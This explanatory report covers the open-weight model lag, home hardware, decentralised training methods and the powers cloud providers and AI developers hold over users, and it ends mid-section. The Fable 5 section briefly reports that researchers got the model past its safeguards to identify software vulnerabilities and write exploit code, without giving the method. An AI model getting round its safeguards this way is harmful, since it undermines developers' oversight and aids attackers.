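Home users may find it more useful to know how quickly a given level of capability moves onto smaller machines. Osman predicts that a model as good as GLM-5.2 will run on a single RTX 5090 by late 2027, about 18 months after his talk. He relies on a published finding that the number of weights needed for a given level of performance has been halving about every three and a half months. At that rate, going from GLM-5.2's 744 billion weights to the 40 billion that fit on the card would take a little over four halvings, or about 15 months, so his forecast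 is consistent with the trend.

However, the trend comes from 51 models and five benchmarks, and it may not hold for agents. Osman's company also benefits if people buy hardware for local AI. Even if he is right, home users would still be about two years behind the frontier, at least in cyber tasks. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from November 2025 to February 2026, and a gaming card would not match it until late 2027.

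### What the benchmarks miss

Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests that their developers haven't seen. *how far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, with private ones. It measures the time between a closed model first passing a score, such as 40%, and an open-weight model passing it. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and the open-weight DeepSeek R1 passed several of the same scores 4.3 months later.

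Across 17 benchmarks, the current lag of open-weight models behind closed ones was 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. The lag is probably shorter on the public benchmarks because some developers train on the questions or on close imitations of them. Flaws in the testing could also explain part of the difference. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosts to keep private questions secret, and some hosts set the models up badly, which can lower their scores. OpenAI also had access to some of the problems in one private benchmark, which may have raised the closed models' scores.

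Epoch AI thinks small models are especially likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks. If so, the lag is probably longer than 10 to 12 months in everyday use. No one seems to have measured the lag on private benchmarks for models that fit on a gaming card, but a year and a half would not be surprising.

Long tasks are harder for weaker models because mistakes accumulate. Suppose one model completes each step of a job correctly 99% of the time and another 97%. If neither can recover from an error, the first finishes a 32-step job 72% of the time and the second only 38%.

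AISI's results show some sign of this. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another large open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the long one. AISI treats the long tasks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

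Much smaller models have more trouble, as the *OpenJarvis* experiments found when a 9-billion-weight model replaced a frontier model in existing agent programs.

A model that scores higher on benchmarks may still be less pleasant to work with. Cloutier and colleagues report that the open-weight Kimi K3 may outscore Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the tests they chose, but they prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to the software Anthropic has built around its model.

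A lag also matters less when the older model is good enough. One programmer who commented on the LessWrong analysis has both Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.6-27B, but sometimes chooses Qwen, the smaller model, because having to supervise it closely helps the programmer keep understanding the code. Qwen still does a lot of the boring work.

### When a good answer takes more computing

Having a model's weights is most valuable when the model is cheap to run. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that models may be getting more expensive to run. AI companies have found that a model often gives better answers if it does more computation for each one, for example by reasoning at length or trying a problem several times. If most future progress comes from this extra computation, an open-weight model will be less attractive because its users will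 have to pay for that computation.

His rule of thumb is that using 10 times as much compute for inference is worth about as much as using 5 times as much (10^0.7) for a model's main training run. By this rule, 100 times as much inference compute is worth about 25 times as much training compute. The gain is largest for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as those in mathematics and programming, and many ways of using extra inference compute stop helping after a point.

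A home machine can do some of this extra work, but slowly. At the 70 tokens a second assumed earlier for the RTX 5090, a 500-token answer takes seven seconds. With 100 times as many tokens, it takes 12 minutes, and the context may no longer fit in memory. A 12-minute wait is acceptable for one hard question, but an agent may need the equivalent of many such answers to finish a job.

In AISI's long test, an agent could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, counting both what the model read and what it wrote. AISI estimated that an attempt of that length would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 at Z.ai's prices and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A person who spent $22,299 on a Mac to run GLM-5.2 would have to make almost 500 such attempts before the machine paid for itself, even with free electricity, and would wait much longer for each one.

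Under these conditions, many people with access to the weights would still rent the chips. They would be free to change hosts, but anyone with more money to spend on computing could get better results from the same weights.

Ord's argument depends on when companies use the extra inference. He also considers the possibility that they use it mainly during training. A model would work on a problem for a long time, and the developer would then train a new model to produce the same result quickly. Anyone who downloaded the new model's weights would get the benefit of that work without paying for it again. Something similar is already helping home users. Epoch AI lists distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one's outputs, among the reasons that home-sized models have kept up as well as they have.

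Companies are likely to do both. Small models can then keep improving, while whoever can afford the most inference still gets the best results on difficult problems.

### What home users still depend on

People can keep a downloaded model permanently, which AISI counts among the benefits of open weights, although it also means that nobody can take back a dangerous one. But a model's knowledge stops at the date of its training, and within a year or two the model will look weak next to newer ones.

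Home users therefore depend on companies continuing to publish weights. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 and Llama 3 but offered Muse Spark, released in April 2026, only as a service. Alibaba has published many of its smaller Qwen models but not Qwen3-Max, which has about a trillion weights. Both decisions make commercial sense because a developer earns nothing directly when someone runs its model at home. Even Osman, a local AI enthusiast, thinks open models will last only if businesses move some of their spending from cloud subscriptions to their own hardware and give developers a reason to keep publishing.

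Home users also need somewhere to download the weights. The best-known site is Hugging Face, which Nvidia agreed to buy in September 2026. Nvidia has a good reason to keep the downloads available, because people who run open-weight models need chips. But it might favour models that run best on its hardware, or give home users less attention than the data centres that bring in most of its revenue.

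This dependence is probably weaker than the dependence on developers. Under a licence such as Gemma 4's, anyone may put a copy on another site, and people can pass files directly to each other. Sharing the largest models in these ways would be inconvenient, though. Downloading a 4-bit copy of Mistral Large 4 takes almost 12 hours at 100 megabits a second, and a site with many such models needs a lot of storage and bandwidth.

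The hardware comes from a few companies that have more profitable customers than home users. In March 2026, during the memory shortage, Apple stopped selling the Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory, and by May the 256-gigabyte version was also unavailable. The 512-gigabyte option returned at the end of October at more than twice its 2025 price, with a delivery wait of several weeks.

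## Can people pool their own machines to build capable AI?

Home users depend on companies to publish new models because one home machine can't train a good one. Many machines together might, and several groups have trained language models over the internet on equipment belonging to different people. The best of these models scores about as well as a large open-weight model from 2023. But the participants who trained it used data-centre servers, and groups relying on gaming graphics cards have trained much smaller models.

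### Why ordinary training needs machines close together

Machines usually share training through data parallelism. Each machine holds a copy of the model and processes different text. At each step, it uses its text to compute a gradient, a list with one number per weight showing how to adjust that weight. The machines average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, which keeps the copies identical. No machine can start the next step until this exchange is finished.

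For a model with 10 billion weights, a gradient at four bytes per number takes up 40 gigabytes. With a standard method of averaging, each machine sends about twice that, or 80 gigabytes. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits a second, which is 7.5 megabytes:

80 gigabytes ÷ 7.5 megabytes a second ≈ 3 hours

Links between servers in a data centre carry tens of gigabytes a second, according to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the start-up Pluralis Research. At 50 gigabytes a second, the same exchange takes 1.6 seconds. Over a run of 60,000 steps, the exchanges add up to 27 hours in the data centre and 20 years over home connections.

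### Training alone and averaging later

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a way to exchange far less. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, divided the machines into groups, each with fast connections inside it but only slow ones to the others. One round of their method goes like this:

1. Every group starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the text.
2. Each group trains its copy alone for several hundred steps.
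3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The difference summarises everything the group changed.
4. The groups average these differences and use the result to update the common model. The update also carries some momentum from earlier rounds, so that the model keeps moving in directions the groups have repeatedly agreed on.
5. Every group receives the updated model, and the next round begins.

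With *k* groups, the average in the fourth step is:

average change = (1 ÷ *k*) × the sum over all groups of (starting weights − group's new weights)

The copies drift apart during the second step, so averaging them might not produce a good model. Douillard and colleagues tested this with eight groups and a model of 150 million weights, exchanging every 500 steps. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training that used the same amount of text and computation but exchanged after every step. Ordinary training reached 14.72 with eight times as many updates, but this took eight times as long. The largest model in these tests had only 400 million weights.

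Later methods also shrink what each group sends. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used one called SparseLoCo, which divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each is rounded to 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position, so a block takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Each group keeps most of what it didn't send and adds it to the next round's changes, so it eventually sends small changes that persist.

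The table applies these methods to the 10-billion-weight model. It counts only the time each participant spends sending data.

| Method and connection | Exchanges in 60,000 steps | Sent per exchange | Total sending time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, data centre | 60,000 | 80 GB | 27 hours |
| Ordinary training, home | 60,000 | 80 GB | 20 years |
| DiLoCo every 500 steps, home | 120 | 80 GB | 15 days |
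| SparseLoCo every 30 steps, home | 2,000 | 0.27 GB | 20 hours |

A home connection can therefore handle the traffic, although participants in the last row also have to download everyone else's changes. With these methods, model quality falls somewhat as more groups join. Epoch AI calculates from the results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that going from one group to eight is like losing a third of the computation. If that pattern continued, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computation as a data centre to train an equally good model.

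Memory is the bigger obstacle for home users, because every group has to hold the whole model. Training needs much more memory than inference, since the machine also stores gradients and running averages for every weight. Common methods use about 16 bytes per weight, or 160 gigabytes for the 10-billion-weight model, while a top gaming card has 32 gigabytes.

### The largest public runs

Most public runs have therefore used data-centre accelerators. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on up to 112 H100s in 14 groups, using DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges. Nous Research, another start-up, followed with Consilience 40B. Lidin and colleagues report that Covenant AI's Covenant-72B required each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200s. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the company Macrocosmos ran a test with an even larger model in 2026.

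The computation column below uses a standard approximation of six operations per weight per token, except for Pluralis-8B, whose computation the company measured. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing scores about 25%. All the MMLU scores come from Lidin and colleagues, who tested the models in the same way.

| Run | Weights | Training tokens | Machines | Operations | MMLU |
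|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants, each holding the full model | 3 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 160 B200s at a time | 5 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | About 60 contributors' machines at a time, mostly with consumer cards, and 44 of the company's | 3 × 10²² | – |
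| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s in five US data centres | 7 × 10²⁰ | – |

Covenant-72B is by far the strongest of these. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6% on the same MMLU test. Llama 2 did better on some tests of common sense, such as HellaSwag, where it scored 84.3% to Covenant's 80.6%. The newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026) described Covenant-72B as a model people would have enjoyed in 2023 or 2024 but might find old-fashioned now.

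Anyone with suitable hardware could join the run, so a stranger might send random numbers or copy somebody else's work. To catch this, a program called a validator tested samples of the contributions. It checked whether adding a participant's changes made the model better at predicting text, and whether the improvement was larger on the text assigned to that participant than on other text. Participants who failed the second test lost points, because they were probably not training on their assigned text. The validator then chose up to 20 contributions each round, and the blockchain network behind the project rewarded participants for useful work.

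Lidin and colleagues report that the participants computed for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged their changes in only 70 seconds, with upload speeds of at most 110 megabits a second and download speeds of at most 500. Those speeds seem too slow for a 70-second exchange. Even after 146-fold compression, each participant's changes to the 72 billion weights take up about 2 gigabytes. Uploading them at 110 megabits a second takes more than two minutes, and downloading those of 19 other participants at 500 takes ten. The real connections were probably faster, but even at the stated speeds, the machines would have spent most of their time computing.

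Participants needed a lot of money or somebody else's servers. Cruz estimates that renting eight B200 GPUs costs about $50 an hour, and argues that almost nobody can join such a run even though it is open to everyone in theory. His company competes with Covenant AI, but his point is fair.

Orion-100B shows only that the technique runs at 100 billion weights. The company stopped training after two days because of the cost. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens of text per weight, or 2 trillion tokens for this model. At Orion's 9,000 tokens a second, that would take seven years.

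### A run on consumer cards

Pluralis avoided the memory problem by dividing the model itself among the machines. Pluralis-8B had seven stages of a few layers each, and each machine held only one stage. A machine received intermediate results from a machine in the previous stage, ran them through its layers, and passed the output on. During training, corrections then travelled back through the stages in reverse order.

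This normally requires even more communication than exchanging gradients, because data crosses between stages for every piece of text. Pluralis designed the model to pass about 100 times less data between stages. Several machines held copies of each stage and kept them roughly in agreement by averaging 5% of their weights every 20 steps while training continued. Software sent more work to the faster machines and bypassed any that had dropped out.

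The run lasted 40 days in May and June 2026. Contributors' machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and when many left at once, the model recovered within a few thousand steps. For each unit of computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s training a similar model. The model's training error was slightly higher than in a comparison run in a data centre. But the comparison model used the same compressed design, so this result doesn't measure how much the compression itself reduced quality.

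Of these runs, Pluralis-8B comes closest to a model built on people's own computers, but it isn't very close. Of the contributors' machines, 55% had a gaming card, either an RTX 4090 or an RTX 5090, and most of the others had expensive workstation or data-centre cards. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, which is typical of a server and almost unheard of in a home PC. Many contributors probably rented or already ran servers with gaming cards in them.

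Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power itself. Its machines ran the first and last stages, which had about 30% of the total, and it contributed four machines to each of the five middle stages. If those machines were as fast as its others, the company supplied more than half of the total.

People tried to join the run from 612 internet addresses, but only 208 got in, mainly because Pluralis limited it to about 60 contributors at a time. In an earlier run, Pluralis trained a 7.5-billion-weight model with more than 1,700 consumer-grade graphics cards.

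Contributing to a run like this doesn't necessarily give people control of the model. Avraham and colleagues want contributors to own it collectively, with each holding only a fragment so that nobody can take the whole model. But in this run, Pluralis decided who could join, and it had machines in every stage and saved copies of their weights, so it could assemble the whole model. A contributor without the full weights has less control over the result than someone who downloads Gemma 4.

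### How far could this scale?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that training frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4 had taken about 1,000 times as much computation as the largest training runs over the internet. Covenant-72B, finished a few months later, used an amount of computation in the same range as those internet runs. Pluralis-8B used about a fifteenth as much as Covenant-72B, or roughly 1/15,000 as much as Grok 4. Frontier training runs have probably grown since that estimate.

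Internet training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, Epoch AI calculates, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doesn't expect that to happen this decade. It thinks the engineering problems are solvable, even at the frontier's scale, but doubts that enough people would contribute enough chips.

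Folding@home is a project in which volunteers' computers simulate proteins. At its peak it ran at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. A hundred days at that speed would be about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, similar to GPT-4's training run. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) put the network at 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million ordinary processors, but warn that training AI is very different work. Folding@home could give each computer a separate job, while machines training a model have to keep exchanging results.

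Newer cards would help. Pluralis-8B averaged about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on roughly 105 machines. If 280,000 similar machines worked together as efficiently, they could do about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, a little under half of Grok 4's total. This estimate is optimistic because no one has coordinated nearly that many machines in one run, and the quality lost through less frequent exchanges would probably grow with more machines.

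Epoch AI's most favourable comparison is Bitcoin, whose network has about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI chips would pay for a frontier-scale training run. But people buy Bitcoin machines to earn money, and Epoch AI based its $30 billion estimate on the building costs of a company that runs industrial mining sites. Bitcoin therefore shows how much hardware a decentralised network can attract when it pays well, but it is weak evidence of what people with computers at home would contribute.

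Based on these comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that internet training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. At the lower end, volunteers could train something like a frontier model of 2023 or 2024, but reaching the upper end would require investors.

### Pooling machines to run a model

People can also combine their machines to run a model, with each machine holding some of its layers. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that needs about 411 gigabytes of memory, would fit across 13 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each, so 13 friends with one card each could run it together.

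Answers would be slow, because each new token has to pass through all 13 machines before the next one can start. If every hop takes 28 milliseconds, the median network delay among Pluralis-8B's contributors, a token takes at least 0.36 seconds and a 500-token answer about three minutes. The machines could work on other people's questions in the meantime, so their total output might still be respectable. The friends would also have to trust each other, because whoever runs one of the machines may be able to reconstruct the text passing through it.

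Pooling works better when nobody is waiting for a particular answer. Prime Intellect split models across machines for SYNTHETIC-2, a project to generate training data. For INTELLECT-2, it used more than 800 machines to produce practice answers for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is trained to favor the approaches that led to its better answers. The machines could use a version of the model that was a few updates old, so slow connections mattered less. Producing the answers took about four times as much computing as updating the weights.

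INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, but Kryś and colleagues cite independent tests in which it seemed to do slightly worse than QwQ-32B. They note that the cause could be a more general problem with this kind of training. Prime Intellect then trained INTELLECT-3, a larger project, in a conventional centralised setting.

### Why the largest owners would keep their lead

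Kryś and colleagues expect low-communication training to let more people build advanced models, but not to displace the leading companies. They distinguish two uses: distributed training, in which one company coordinates several data centres it controls, and decentralised training, in which a community contributes the machines and nobody is in charge. No project had fully achieved decentralised training when they wrote.

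They argue that these methods reduce the need for fast connections but not the need for chips. If a community finds a better method, a company with far more chips can usually adopt it quickly. Large companies can also afford equipment that most communities can't, such as very fast memory, which often makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced accelerators.

Large companies have developed and used methods for training AI across separate sites. Google, the largest owner of AI compute, developed DiLoCo. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, as Google did with Gemini 1.5. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could divide a 10-gigawatt training run among a dozen sites, though Epoch AI expects companies to build bigger single sites first.

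Low-communication methods help outsiders more than large companies, which already have fast links. Without these methods, a community can hardly combine its machines at all, which explains why internet runs have grown so quickly from almost nothing. But the remaining benefit is limited. Pluralis's network already worked at 63% of a data centre's efficiency, so reaching full efficiency would make it only about 1.6 times as productive. Nearly all of the thousandfold gap comes from having fewer chips, which better communication can't fix.

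Whether decentralised training also gives more people access depends on what else is available. Today anyone can download a model far better than Covenant-72B for free. Kryś and colleagues think decentralised training could become especially significant if the companies that now publish weights stopped doing so. It might also let communities train models on data that people won't send to an AI company, such as private conversations or recordings from their cars, because each participant can train on their own data without handing it over.

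## What can data-centre owners do to those who depend on them?

Anyone who uses a closed frontier model depends on a company that controls a data centre, and often on two. A programmer who pays for OpenAI's models depends both on OpenAI and on the cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Oracle, that rent it most of its chips. OpenAI can end the programmer's access, and the cloud companies can stop renting chips to OpenAI.

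Cloud companies and AI developers have much the same powers over their customers, but use them differently.

| Power | Cloud company over its customers | AI developer over its users |
|---|---|---|
| Set prices | Raise the rent on servers and chips | Raise the price of a subscription or of each token |
| Ration capacity | Limit how many chips a customer can rent | Limit how much a user can ask |
| Observe use | See what a customer rents and when | Read questions and answers |
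| Forbid uses | Ban kinds of content or activity | Refuse individual requests |
| Change the product | Retire a type of server or service | Replace or retrain the model |
| End service | Switch off the customer's machines | Close an account or withdraw a model |

A cloud company's powers are less precise than an AI developer's. It can switch off everything a customer runs, but it doesn't normally alter the customer's software. An AI developer can refuse one question and answer the next, or replace the model overnight.

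Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls this "private governance", because a company's contracts and technical decisions can affect people much as public rules do. He thinks the risk is greatest when people need the service, can't easily replace it, can't see how the company makes its decisions and have no effective way to challenge them.

### Cloud companies and their customers

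Cloud prices fell for years, but data-centre owners can also raise them. In January 2026 AWS raised the price of reserving some of its Nvidia GPU servers by about 15%. Some customers can respond by leaving. The software company 37signals moved seven applications from AWS to its own hardware and saved $10 million over five years, according to Unmitigated Risk's *You're Not Outsourcing Infrastructure. You're Outsourcing Capability*. But those were ordinary business programs, and a company training a large AI model would have to find thousands of scarce chips somewhere else.

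When chips are scarce, the cloud company also decides who gets them. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) noted reports that Microsoft was rationing access to its hardware and had considered sharing AI servers with Oracle. OpenAI, which relied on Microsoft at the time, was also short of hardware, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that "the less people that use the tool, the better". A cloud company that sells its own AI products will obviously be tempted to supply them first.

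Cloud companies sometimes withdraw services. Google closed IoT Core, which connected sensors and other devices to its cloud, in August 2023 after giving customers a year to move. Customers who rent plain servers are at less risk, because another company's servers can usually run the same programs.

A cloud company can learn a lot about a customer without reading any files, because it knows how much computing the customer uses and how fast that is growing. Unmitigated Risk gives this as a reason major retailers avoid AWS, whose parent company, Amazon, competes with them. But cloud companies have commercial reasons not to look inside customers' data. According to TechCentral, when Amazon suspends a customer, it justifies the decision with public material, such as screenshots of posts.

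Amazon suspended Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, from its cloud service, AWS, in January 2021. Parler was paying AWS more than $300,000 a month, BuzzFeed News reported. On 17 November 2020 Amazon sent Parler two examples of violent posts and asked what it was doing about such content, according to Axios' *Amazon says violent posts prompted Parler shutdown* (2021). By 9 January 2021, three days after rioters attacked the US Capitol, Amazon had reported 98 examples. It told Parler that the site posed "a very real risk to public safety" and that it would suspend the account at the end of the next day.

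Apple and Google removed Parler's app from their stores at about the same time. John Matze, Parler's chief executive, called this "a coordinated attack by the tech giants to kill competition", according to DW's *Tech giants block "free-speech" app Parler*. Parler sued Amazon for antitrust violations, breach of contract and interference with its business, and asked the court to restore its hosting in the meantime.

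In *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services Inc*, Judge Rothstein (2021) refused to order Amazon to host Parler again, finding that Parler was unlikely to win on any of its three claims. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services* points out that Parler didn't deny its users had broken Amazon's rules, though it said it was working on the problem. Rothstein also rejected the argument that the public interest favoured making Amazon host violent content, according to Legal IT Insider's *Judge denies Parler's request for reinstatement by Amazon Web Services*.

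Matze had warned that Parler might be offline for up to a week. Eleven days after Amazon suspended it, Parler had only a basic web page that relied on a Russian-owned service, according to *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back* (Rosenblatt, 2021). The full site returned with a smaller hosting company in mid-February, about five weeks after the suspension.

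For those five weeks, Amazon's decision stopped people from calling for violence on Parler. It also stopped Parler's other users from posting there, including those who had broken no rules. Nobody can say how much violence it prevented, because people who wanted to organise an attack could use other sites.

Microsoft used the same power against part of a government. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing a huge volume of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated, said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and in September disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. Its president, Brad Smith, said that Microsoft doesn't provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. An Israeli official told reporters that the decision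 would not damage the military's operational capabilities.

Microsoft therefore stopped the use of those services for mass surveillance, but probably not the surveillance itself. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the recordings and planned to store them with Amazon. Microsoft said it had reviewed its own business records without reading the unit's files. Because it had promised its customers privacy, it had to rely on journalists to find out what one of them was doing.

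Microsoft also cut off a customer whose conduct it had not objected to. Nayara Energy, an Indian company that owns about 8% of the country's oil-refining capacity, is 49% owned by Russia's Rosneft. The European Union sanctioned Nayara in July 2025, and within days its staff lost access to their Microsoft email and messaging. Nayara complained that Microsoft had acted unilaterally and cut it off from its own data and from products it had paid for, although neither Indian nor American law required this. It sued in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them and said it was discussing continuity of service with the EU.

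Microsoft had a real legal problem, because it does a lot of business in Europe. But the Nayara case is more worrying than Parler's for companies outside the United States and the EU. A refinery in India lost its email because an American company chose to apply a European decision there.

### AI developers and their users

An AI developer can usually see much more than a cloud company, because its service works by reading what people write. This sometimes allows it to stop serious crimes. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group of hackers, which it linked to the Chinese state, was using Claude to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. The hackers had already succeeded in a few cases, but Anthropic banned the accounts it identified and warned the organisations affected. It could not have done this if the hackers had been running an open-weight model on their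 own machines.

The records that make such investigations possible can also end up in court. In January 2026 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs, according to Unmitigated Risk. The following month, a judge in another case ruled that lawyer-client confidentiality did not protect 31 documents that a defendant had made with a commercial AI tool and then given to his lawyers, so prosecutors could use them.

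Developers enforce many of their bans automatically. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, to block help with cyberattacks. It sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A programmer looking for flaws in their own code may therefore be refused.

A developer can also replace a model that people like. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT the same day. Some users had become attached to GPT-4o and complained, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

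### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and, to selected partners only, Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either one. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

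Conversations already under way with Fable 5 ended with an error message, and new ones used another model, according to 9to5Mac. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software also got errors. Customers who bought access through AWS lost it too, because AWS withdrew the model "for all users in all regions" at Anthropic's request, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. A writer at ServeTheHome described a software project that stopped immediately because the older Claude models were much less accurate at the work.

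The government feared that people could bypass the model's safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter gave no details of the threat and argued that one narrow flaw was no reason to recall a model that hundreds of millions of people could use.

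Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the suspension prevented little harm, because anyone who wanted that help could get it elsewhere. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result.

Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after withdrawing it, with a new classifier and new limits on use. The classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. Subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, and after that they needed credits to use it.

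The government decided to suspend Fable 5, but the suspension took effect so quickly because the model ran only on machines that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a popular program for writing code with AI. It offers its own models alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and pays these companies for access. Palazzolo reported in *The Power of Defaults* that Cursor and similar customers were suffering because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly held their prices steady instead of cutting them. Steady prices hurt an app with a fixed subscription because it earns less from each subscriber as people use the models more.

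On 14 August 2026 SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion. SpaceX develops Grok, a rival to OpenAI's models, and belongs to Elon Musk, who had spent years in dispute with OpenAI. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new models before then.

OpenAI gave its reasons in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026). It said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, because Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI. It added that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, his AI company, had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner.

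Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, which many users found hard to believe.

The cutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new cutoff date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement that kept OpenAI's models in the program, by then renamed Grok Build, and added the newer GPT-6 models. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs.

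OpenAI hasn't said what those protections are, so it is hard to judge whether it solved a real security problem or used the threat to get better terms. Clubic repeats TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX may hope OpenAI will rent its data centres. Both are plausible, but neither company has confirmed them.

### What limits these powers

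Contracts protect customers mainly by giving them time. Parler had about a day to find a new host, while Cursor had 76 days, the longest notice its contract provided for, which left time to negotiate. Even a long notice period may not be enough for an AI developer. Reflection AI, a start-up that develops open-weight models, has agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for chips until the end of 2029. Either company can end the contract on 90 days' notice after the first three months, according to OODAloop. Finding that many chips elsewhere could easily take longer than 90 days, and the interruption could come halfway through training a model.

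Customers can sometimes go to court, but most of these contracts are the provider's standard terms and give the provider wide discretion. A court denied Parler's request, and Microsoft restored Nayara's service before a court had ruled.

Rival suppliers often help more. When OpenAI announced the cutoff, an Anthropic co-founder promised Cursor more computing power for Claude models. Constantin notes that programmers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by connecting their own OpenAI accounts. Having several suppliers is less useful when they all face the same pressure. A government order can bind every provider in a country, and no rival had a licence to offer Fable 5 independently of Anthropic.

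Switching also takes work, even where another supplier is willing. A business that has tested its prompts and software with one model has to test them again with the next. It may also have to move its data and retrain its staff. Governments can make the move easier through competition law and rules on switching.

The largest customers have bargaining strength because a data centre without tenants loses money quickly. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. In January 2025 it agreed that OpenAI could buy new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft chose not to supply it. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up this right of first refusal as part of a deal in which OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A small business renting a few GPUs couldn't negotiate such terms. Individual ChatGPT users can't either, though the return of GPT-4o suggests that complaints from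 enough of them can have an effect.

AI developers can also build their own data centres. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for sites in Texas and New York with the cloud company Fluidstack. A developer that owns its chips still needs chip makers and a power supply, but no cloud company can raise the price of those chips' use or stop renting them to it. This does not help the developer's users, and it may leave them slightly worse off, because a developer with spare chips of its own has less need to offer its model through several clouds.

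A small business that has built its product around one closed model is probably in the weakest position under Marciniak's four conditions. A person with a chatbot subscription can switch to a competitor in a few minutes, and a large company can negotiate or buy its own hardware.

### Hiding data from the owner of the machine

Confidential computing removes much of data-centre owners' power to observe their users. Before sending data, the user's device can check that the server will keep it hidden from the company that runs the server.

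Apple introduced a system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. The general method has four steps:

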